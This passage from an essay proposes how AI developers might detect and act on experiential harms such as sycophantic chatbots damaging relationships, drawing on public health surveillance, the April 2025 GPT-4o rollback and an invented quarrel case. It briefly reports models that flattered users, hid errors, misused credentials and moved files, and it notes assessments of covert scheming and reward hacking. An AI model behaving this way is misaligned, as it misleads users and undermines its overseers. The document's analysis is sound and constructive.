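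Lewin and colleagues warn against concluding from a shortage of data that restraint is rare, because it may only mean that few researchers have looked. High confidence that some women experience force also doesn't show how many do. Similarly, a finding about chatbots could receive a high confidence rating while applying to one user in 10,000.

The method began in work on a 2012 WHO guideline. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* reports that the first version covered only methodological limitations and coherence. The finding about restraints would have looked much stronger under that version, because its main weakness was the lack of data. Researchers have also considered adding a fifth component for bias in which studies get published. That component would matter a great deal for AI, because companies do much of the research and decide what to release.

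Some qualitative researchers object to synthesis because they think an interview study makes sense only in its own setting, so combining several damages all of them. Lewin and colleagues reply that people's experiences are real whoever studies them, that comparing studies can deepen understanding, and that reviewers can choose methods that preserve context. The reply is convincing for practical findings. If health volunteers in several countries all say that they walk too far, combining their accounts loses little. The reply is less convincing for accounts of, say, a quarrel between a father and son, which may mean something quite different in Seoul than in Stockholm.

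The guidance leaves some context out of summaries on purpose. In one example, the original summary began by listing the volunteers' countries, including Angola, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and the improved version refers only to "lay health workers and supervisors". The countries move to another column because naming them in the summary might make a general problem look local. But a busy official may read only the summary, so reviewers of AI research should keep the place there whenever it might explain the harm.

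### From an account to a question that can be counted

None of these methods estimates prevalence. To estimate it, researchers have to turn what they heard into a question whose answer is a number. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. The question reads "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

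For the woman who stopped telling her partner about her days, the question might be, "Among adults who live with a partner and talk to a companion chatbot most evenings, how many stop confiding in their partner per year?" Researchers would have to decide what counts as "most evenings" and whether someone who still discusses the shopping with their partner has stopped confiding. The question also leaves out why she withdrew and what the evenings had been like before.

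To answer such a question, an analyst estimates both the amount of harm and the exposure. The best source is a direct measurement, such as a registry. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if there are none, asks experts for a plausible range. When the range spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate. Giving none would probably be right in the woman's case today, and the lack of an estimate would be a good reason to pay for a survey.

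Mengesha and colleagues used this method for their estimate, mentioned earlier, of harmful chatbot replies about self-harm. The exposure is the number of American conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They calculated that weekly American chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied OpenAI's weekly rate for ChatGPT to all of them to estimate the number of these conversations. They then multiplied that number by the estimated share of poor replies.

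| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with harmful replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.57 of its former level (1.7 divided by 3, using the rounded growth figures). A person who sought help in 2025 was therefore much less likely to get a harmful reply, but about 1.6 million more conversations contained one because many more people were using chatbots. Both results are true, so a company and a campaigner could accurately report opposite trends.

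Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four classes. Harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure isn't, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. They class the self-harm case as mitigating with medium confidence. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the simulation put the probability of mitigating at 58.6 per cent, unclassifiable at 31.6 per cent and escalating at 9.8 per cent. They also warn readers to look at the totals as well as the class, which is sensible because "mitigating" sounds reassuring even though the problem grew by two-thirds.

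The improvement depends entirely on the estimated share of poor replies, which came from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. That share was 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The yearly figure of 33 per cent averages seven months at 60 per cent with five months at much lower rates. If the estimates are right, the drop coincided with new models, and a monthly comparison would have shown this much more clearly.

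The method also requires the analyst to know what to count. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that applying it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". An analyst in early 2024 could have counted harmful replies about suicide, but probably would not have thought to count people who grieved for a withdrawn model. Researchers find new harms to count through interviews, community feedback and forum posts.

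### A test against official crash records

Reading accounts, as well as counting them, is useful even for car crashes, which are much easier to count than failing relationships. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the course of an AI harm into six phases, from no evidence that it occurs, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They then tested whether statistical rules could identify the phase of self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database alone. California was a good place to check this, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them.

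The researchers applied the same rules to each month in both sets of records. The rules assigned the same phase to both sets in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This is almost no agreement beyond chance (kappa = 0.062). The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123).

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. In 54 per cent of the months, the phases could not match because the database had no incidents, while the official records had at least one collision every month. In the remaining months, the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. This is slightly better than chance, but too weak to base a safety decision on.

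Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves, using what they knew about the industry. They noted when Waymo's cars first appeared in Californian incidents, when its competitor Cruise arrived in 2022, and when Cruise withdrew after an accident in October 2023. From this, they recovered two important boundaries in the official data.

It was only a modest success, because the researchers read the reports themselves instead of using an independent panel, and because the boundaries mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. But the reports contained details that a monthly count omits, such as which company was involved and whether its service was new. Mobula and colleagues report that the analysis cell divided its work in a similar way during the earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo, with epidemiologists finding patterns in the data and social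 scientists explaining their causes. Experts who read accounts of experiential harm would have less evidence to work with, because there is no official record they can use to check their conclusions.

### An invented case of an assistant that takes sides

In this invented case, a company updates its general-purpose AI assistant on 1 March, and the assistant then begins to side with users in quarrels. The company hasn't noticed. By June, accounts have arrived from three places.

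A counselling service in Manchester has reviewed its notes on 60 couples, with their permission. In nine cases, one partner had asked the assistant about an argument and been told they were right. University researchers in Nairobi have interviewed 24 students about daily life and technology, and five described the same experience after a quarrel with a relative. A researcher in São Paulo has collected 40 forum posts on the subject by 22 people, mostly about colleagues. Half of the posts appeared in the week after a popular video about the assistant.

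The three teams agree on shared codes and keep one local code each:

| | Manchester | Nairobi | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Notes on 60 couples | Interviews with 24 students | 40 posts by 22 people |
| Assistant took the user's side | 9 couples | 5 students | 22 people |
| User cut off contact | 2 couples | 1 student | 4 people |
| Other person's account | 6 couples | Not sought | None found |
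| Quarrel came after the update | 8 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Unclear |
| Local code | Reading the reply aloud as a verdict | Going around the family mediator | Forwarding the reply to a manager |

A total of 36 cases would be misleading because it mixes couples with individuals, and because the São Paulo researcher looked only for people with this complaint. Combining the other two sites gives 14 out of 84, or 17 per cent, but this is no better as an estimate because couples in counselling quarrel more than most couples. The rush of posts after the video probably reflects more reporting rather than more cases.

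The matrix is still very useful for showing where a behaviour occurs. The same behaviour has come up with partners, relatives and colleagues, at sites that recruited participants in different ways. The Nairobi code also suggests how the harm might work. Students there would normally have taken a quarrel with their father to an aunt or uncle, who would have heard both sides, but the assistant advised them to confront him directly. The Manchester team can now ask whether the couples in its study used to take their quarrels to a friend who heard both sides.

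The teams then use the four CERQual components to judge their confidence in each finding, although these were designed for reviews of published studies. They have moderate confidence that, since the update, some users have finished conversations with the assistant more certain that they were right. The forum posts are unverified, and two students said the assistant had told them to apologise, but the accounts are otherwise consistent. Experiments in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise also support the finding. The teams have low confidence that the assistant caused anyone to cut off contact, because only seven accounts mention this, most are brief, and several of the relationships were already close to breaking down.

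Next, the company turns the better-supported finding into a question: "Each month, in how many conversations where an adult describes a quarrel and asks for advice does the assistant say the user is right, having heard only one side?" Trained coders read a random sample of 400 such conversations from February and another 400 from April, all from users who agreed to have their conversations read.

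The assistant took the user's side in 20 per cent of the February sample and 45 per cent of the April one. The margins of error are about 4 and 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Conversations about quarrels also rose from 200,000 to 220,000 a month, so the monthly number of one-sided verdicts rose from about 40,000 to 99,000. Under the scheme of Mengesha and colleagues, the problem is escalating.

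This count covers only what the assistant wrote, so the company still doesn't know how many relationships suffered. It could have found out more by giving the update to a random half of its users first. Suppose it had then surveyed 1,000 people from each half who had asked about a quarrel, and found that a month later 4 per cent of those with the update had lost touch with the other person, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. The true difference could plausibly be from −0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The company would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of one point.

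## From a qualitative finding to a developer's incident process

The company in the invented case now knows that its assistant takes sides in quarrels. Its next steps depend on its incident process, which is how a developer receives, sorts, checks, rates, fixes and reports problems with a deployed system. Developers publish little about how they handle users' reports of harm. The fullest description of a real case comes from OpenAI, which released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

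### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

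Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and usage were compared with other people's. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching emotional reliance.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some who tested this update were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against good figures and released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

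OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

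Some of the replies were potentially harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The episode is strong evidence of how the model behaved but weak evidence of how it affected people's lives, because the user was pretending and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

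Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first statement lacking in detail, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair, but an outage ends when the service comes back. If a man sent his sister a furious message on ChatGPT's advice that Saturday, restoring the old model would not have undone it. Neither statement describes any attempt to ask users what they had done on the model's advice.

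This case also doesn't show that testers' instincts are usually right. OpenAI described their unease because the launch went badly. If testers feel uneasy about half of all launches, and most of those launches turn out fine, their unease is a poor reason to block one. A developer could learn how reliable these warnings are by recording each one and what followed. It could also make a vague warning more precise before launch by asking the tester which exchanges felt off, running those exchanges on the old and new models, and having people compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. That would probably take a day or two.

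### What OpenAI has done since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also promised tests for flattery, an optional trial phase for users to comment before a release, and announcements of even subtle updates. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard testing for new models. Outsiders can't easily check the promise about blocking launches, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace.

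OpenAI's most formal incident process covers model misalignment rather than experiential harms. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 along with six incident reports, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which models behave against its intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. In the six cases, models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. All six arose while OpenAI was training or testing unreleased models.

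This is a useful precedent because OpenAI committed to publishing individual cases. But a process that starts from what a model does inside the company will not detect a woman's withdrawal from her partner. Anthropic's study of flattery in relationship advice, which led it to change its training, comes closer, though it started with the company's own conversation logs rather than a complaint from someone whose partner had asked Claude for advice.

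### How health agencies follow up a rumour

Health agencies handle vague warnings more systematically. Besides counting confirmed cases, they collect unstructured reports of anything unusual, such as a teacher's call about five pupils with the same rash or a news story about dead poultry. Public health specialists call this event-based surveillance, and WHO published guidance on it in 2014.

The teacher's call is a signal, an unverified indication that a harm may be occurring. In triage, an officer checks whether it duplicates an earlier report and whether it could matter to public health. In verification, someone contacts the school or the local clinic to check whether it is true. A verified signal becomes an "event", and staff carry out a risk assessment to judge how serious it is, who is exposed and how far it might spread. The response can range from continued monitoring to closing the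 school.

Agencies ask for little evidence at the start and more at each later step, so a teacher can make a report without naming a disease or finding 50 other teachers who agree. But officials in the North Kivu Ebola outbreak often took notice of a complaint only after it had become flagrant.

The 7-1-7 target, which Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed in The Lancet in 2021, adds deadlines. Under the target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day after detection to notify the responsible health authority, and seven more days to complete a set of early response actions, which include starting an investigation, getting laboratory confirmation and communicating with the people affected.

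Aaron Bochner and colleagues reported in The Lancet Global Health in 2023 on 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries detected 54 per cent of the events in time, notified the authorities in time for 71 per cent and completed the early response in time for 49 per cent. They met all three deadlines for only 27 per cent. If the stages had been independent, that figure would have been about 19 per cent, so events that met one deadline were somewhat more likely to meet the others. The study could include only events that somebody eventually noticed, so it overstates how often countries detect events in time.

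Even a target that countries usually miss is useful, because it shows which stage failed. A developer that measured only the total time from release to repair would not know whether it was slow to hear about a problem or slow to act on it.

| Step | In an outbreak | At a developer | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A teacher reports five similar rashes | A counsellor reports that an assistant takes sides | A slow estrangement has no clear first day |
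| Triage | An officer checks relevance and duplicates | Staff group reports by what changed in people's lives | Support categories usually describe faults in the product |
| Verification | A visit and a laboratory test | Staff read a sample of conversations and interview those affected | This can confirm what the assistant wrote, but rarely what caused a break-up |
| Risk assessment | Severity, exposure and likely spread | The same, using accounts and usage figures | No registry shows how many relationships have suffered |
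| Response | Treatment, isolation, vaccination | New instructions, withdrawal, retraining | The company may earn money from the behaviour |

The middle deadline also has no good equivalent, because for most experiential harms there is no public authority to notify. But a developer has one advantage over a health ministry responding to an epidemic. It can change its product everywhere within a day, as OpenAI did.

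### A report form that keeps people's words

This proposed design combines the methods from the earlier sections. It starts with the report form because anything the form leaves out will be hard to recover.

Recording a harm under a standard term can lose the detail that distinguishes it, as a case from drug safety shows. In October 2002 the BBC programme Panorama examined paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, and viewers sent in 1,374 emails. Charles Medawar, Andrew Herxheimer and colleagues analysed them, and later compared users' accounts with reports that health professionals had filed with the British regulator. People who had reduced their dose or stopped taking the drug described electric shocks in the head. In the official data, this sensation could appear as "paraesthesia", the standard term for tingling and similar feelings. The term was accurate, but it also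 covered pins and needles in a foot, so anyone counting cases of paraesthesia couldn't tell the two apart.

People who write in after a critical television programme are not a random sample, so the emails couldn't be used to estimate how common the shocks were. But they contained information that the standard codes had removed. Britain began accepting reports directly from patients in 2005.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a husband writes that an assistant told his wife he was a narcissist, and that she now reads its replies aloud at dinner, a support agent might file this under "tone of response". The form should therefore keep the original words permanently, with any codes stored beside them:

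- what happened, in the person's own words;
- what has changed in their life, and since when;
- who is affected, and who was using the AI;
- the product, with dates and messages if they have them;
- what else was going on at the time;
- how serious they consider it, and whether it is continuing;
- what they would like to happen;
- whether the company may contact them.

Several of these fields adapt the codebook that Rowe and colleagues applied to Reddit posts. The question about other events is there because an account is better evidence if it is written before anyone argues about causes.

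Anyone should be able to file a report, with or without an account, including former users, partners, relatives, counsellors, teachers and outside researchers. Rowe and colleagues point out that product and complaint logs may miss harms because AI affects many people who don't use it. Employees should file reports too, so that a tester's unease is recorded with a date and an example. If a report suggests that someone is in danger, a trained person should read it the same day, without waiting for the steps below.

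### What should trigger a rapid assessment

A simple count won't work as a trigger. If a product has 500 million users and one in a million wrongly blames it for a quarrel each month, the company will receive 500 mistaken reports a month. A threshold of 100 would always be exceeded there, while a small company might never reach it. These four triggers, any one of which is enough, depend less on size:

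- one credible account of severe harm, such as a suicide attempt or a loss of contact with reality;
- three accounts of the same change from sources that did not prompt one another, if the company has not assessed that change in the past six months;
- a doubling of similar reports per million users in the month after a release;
- two testers who independently object to a model's behaviour before launch.

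The numbers are starting points. After a year, the company should compare the assessments that found a problem with those that didn't, and adjust the numbers.

A rapid assessment should take no more than three weeks. Staff would read a random sample of relevant conversations from consenting users and interview 20 to 30 people, including some who are close to users, such as partners. The findings should fit on two pages, with a few complete stories attached.

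The assessors then rate severity on four scales:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Spoils a day | Weakens a relationship or skill | Ends a relationship or career, or endangers life |
| Duration | Days | Weeks | Months or longer |
| Reversibility | Ends when the behaviour stops | Takes effort or help to repair | Probably permanent |
| Spread | Isolated accounts | Several settings | A large share of users, or of one group |

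Developers should not combine the ratings for depth, reversibility and spread into a single score. Multiplying depth by the number of people affected would let a nuisance to millions outrank severe harm to a few. A case should be urgent if the harm is deep or hard to reverse, however few people are affected. Spread should then determine the size of the response.

### Acting before the cause is certain

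By the deadline, the company will often know that its product behaves in a certain way but not whether that behaviour has damaged anyone's life. It can still compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that the behaviour contributes to the harm, L the loss that a given step would prevent if so, and C the cost of that step. The step is worth taking when

$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

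If a step's downside is a tenth as large as the harm it might prevent, the step is worth taking whenever the probability of that harm is above 10 per cent. Nobody can measure the harm of an estrangement exactly, but a rough ratio is often enough, because changing an assistant's instructions takes little effort and is easy to undo. The rule can also be a reason not to act. Withdrawing a companion that people rely on does considerable harm, as the grief over GPT-4o showed, so it needs better evidence or a gentler step, such as advance notice.

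Each assessment also needs a named owner with the authority to change the product. Change comes sooner when the people who hear the complaints can also act on them, as with burials in the Congo outbreak. At a developer, the owner should therefore be someone responsible for the model's behaviour, not someone in public relations.

Reasonable deadlines would be two working days to read a report, seven days to verify the behaviour once a trigger is met, and seven more to decide. The owner may decide to do nothing but must record the reasons and a date for looking again. Within 30 days of a report, the company should tell everyone who left contact details what it found, what it changed and what it still doesn't know. People who report anonymously could look up the reply with a case number.

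### The quarrel case, from report to reply

Under this design, the company in the invented case might have handled the accounts that followed its update of 1 March like this:

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Signal | The São Paulo researcher files a report. Staff note that half the posts followed a popular video |
| 27 May | Triage | The Nairobi team reports the same behaviour, and staff link the two |
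| 1 June | Trigger | Manchester becomes the third independent source. The head of model behaviour becomes the owner |
| 8 June | Verification | Coders have read 800 conversations: one-sided verdicts rose from 20 per cent in February to 45 per cent in April |
| 12 June | Decision | The owner orders new instructions and holds back the next update until it passes a test on quarrels |
| 15 June | Response | A random half of users get the new instructions, and the rest get them a week later |
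| 18 June | Reply | The company writes to all three teams |
| 10 July | Check | In a new sample of 400 conversations, 24 per cent contain one-sided verdicts |

Reading 800 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 133 hours, or a week for four coders. The assessors rate depth as medium for most people and high for the seven who cut off contact, though they have low confidence that the assistant caused any of those breaks. The spread is high, at about 99,000 one-sided verdicts a month. Under Mengesha and colleagues' scheme, an escalating problem like this one calls for an urgent response and an investigation of causes.

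The owner can act without settling whether the assistant ended any relationship. The changed behaviour is certain, new instructions take little effort, and experiments have shown that flattering replies make people less willing to apologise. When the company writes to the three teams, it should say that it has confirmed the bias but doesn't know how many relationships suffered.

Interviews held in the same fortnight improve the fix. The first draft of the instructions tells the assistant to refuse to judge any quarrel. The Nairobi students had explained that they would once have gone to an aunt or uncle who heard both sides, so the second draft has the assistant ask whether there is someone both people trust. Then a woman tells an interviewer that her partner monitors her phone and controls her money. An assistant that urged her to consider his point of view could put her in danger, so the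 owner adds an exception for signs of abuse and asks domestic violence specialists to review the replies before release.

Introducing the instructions a week apart also creates a comparison. At 220,000 conversations a month, about 51,000 people would ask about a quarrel that week if each asked only once, or roughly 25,700 in each half. To detect a one-point difference in lost relationships a month later, the company would need answers from 5,300 people per group, about one in five, which is possible but far from guaranteed.

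Detection was the slowest stage, taking eighty days from the update to the first report. Over that time, at 220,000 conversations a month, the assistant gave roughly 147,000 more one-sided verdicts than if their share had stayed at 20 per cent. Testing the assistant on a few hundred invented quarrels before launch would have been much quicker, but the company would have had to know that quarrels were worth testing. It can now run that test before every release.

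### What European law asks developers to monitor

Existing law gives developers some reasons to build such a process but does not require it. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. Neither this duty nor the reporting duty in Article 73 would normally cover the woman's chatbot or the assistant that takes sides.

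The Act might cover the pharmacist's tool if it counts as a high-risk medical device. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including awareness that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Evidence that pharmacists have stopped checking prescriptions themselves would therefore be relevant to the provider's monitoring, even if the tool's accuracy hadn't changed.

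Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI looks more promising at first. It applies to the most capable models, whose providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular dialogue with affected people, and watching public forums and social media. A developer could cite it to justify almost every method in the earlier sections.

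But this monitoring is meant to detect systemic risks. The code specifies four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider other possible risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. Turning large numbers of people against their relatives might qualify as manipulation, but loneliness among a few hundred couples probably would not.

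Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies how to analyse the data. A developer can therefore adopt interviews, severity scales and deadlines, or just add up star ratings. They also point out that serious incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. Even if a harm qualified for reporting, other developers with the same problem might not learn of it.

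### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors could check whether a developer acts on the accounts it receives. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports.

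OpenAI followed with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The subjects of their work, and of METR's first report from inside Anthropic, are technical:

| Assessor | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's own research |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the systems that monitor for it |
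| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) |

None of these assessments includes interviews with users or the people around them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas that OpenAI had named for outside review earlier, in September, including whether its safety arguments are sound and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

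Transluce's work comes closest, because flattery can be a form of manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read selected tests and many transcripts from training and evaluation, but they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. They could discover that OpenAI has no good test for whether a model takes sides in a quarrel, but they could not see effects on users' lives, such as a couple in Manchester who have stopped speaking.

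The terms of access matter more for interviews than for other evidence. Mowshowitz reproduces Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. Under that agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A similar rule for experiential harm would let a company hold back a support worker's account of a pattern in complaints, since what the worker noticed may not be written down anywhere.

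Critics also want assessors to be able to talk to staff freely. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

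METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that broad access is not enough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data over eleven weeks, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Some of the redacted evidence may have been commercially sensitive. Accounts of broken friendships would seldom reveal trade secrets, so a company would have less reason to redact them, but the assessor would have to protect the people involved.

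### Objections from inside a company

An open form will fill with irrelevant reports, and staff will have to read through them. At two minutes each, 10,000 reports a month take about 333 hours to read, or roughly two full-time staff, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford. Small companies will receive fewer reports. A language model can group similar reports, provided that people still read everything it flags as serious and a random sample of the rest.

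Rapid assessments take more staff time. At the rate Nevedal and colleagues recorded for rapid analysis in US veterans' health care, 30 one-hour interviews would need about 246 hours of analysis, plus the time spent interviewing. A team of four could finish in about two weeks. A company that could run only ten assessments a year would have to choose between cases, and it should choose by the depth and reversibility of the harm instead of the number of complaints. A start-up with five employees could not realistically carry out the full design, but it could still keep people's original words, reply to them and make someone responsible for each case.

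Privacy is a harder problem, because a husband who reports his wife's use of a chatbot discloses something about her that she may not want the company to know. Staff should not look up her conversations because of his report or confirm to him that she has an account. They can still compare his description with other reports and look for the behaviour in conversations that users have agreed to let staff read. Some reports will remain unverified, and a controlling partner could file a false one. These are further reasons not to act against an individual user based on a relative's report. The company should also store the reports separately, keep them from its marketing staff and delete identifying details on a fixed date.

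A company that judges its own product also has a conflict of interest. Flattery pleases users in the short term, so the person responsible for fixing it may also be responsible for the metrics that the fix would lower. It would help to let an outside member of the review panel open an assessment, and to provide a way to take disagreements past management. For example, Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. A company could send a similar committee every decision to take no action on a severe harm. These measures would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the company would still decide which outsiders to invite and what they can read.

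The most serious objection is that developers will do nothing with the finding. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to code what followed 1,060 publicly reported AI incidents. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of cases. Only 15 per cent involved any remedy for those affected, 6 per cent mentioned compensation, and in 4 per cent the organisation discontinued a product or feature. Some companies may have made changes without announcing them, so the true figures could be higher. But these incidents had already reached the news, and private accounts of a failing marriage would put less pressure on a company.

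Requiring publication doesn't guarantee action either. Xiao and colleagues give the example of New York City's law on AI in hiring, under which employers must publish audit results but need not correct any bias the audits find. The tracker used in the Congo outbreak had a similar weakness wherever teams had not committed to a recommendation.

Deadlines and written refusals show when a company hasn't acted, though they can't force it to act. Each quarter, the company could publish how many assessments it opened, how many found a problem, how many decisions are overdue and how many people received a reply. It should list severe cases separately, so that an unanswered report of a suicide attempt isn't obscured by a larger number of minor fixes, such as reworded help pages. It should also ask the people who filed reports whether anything has improved, because a company can close a case on time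 while the harm continues.
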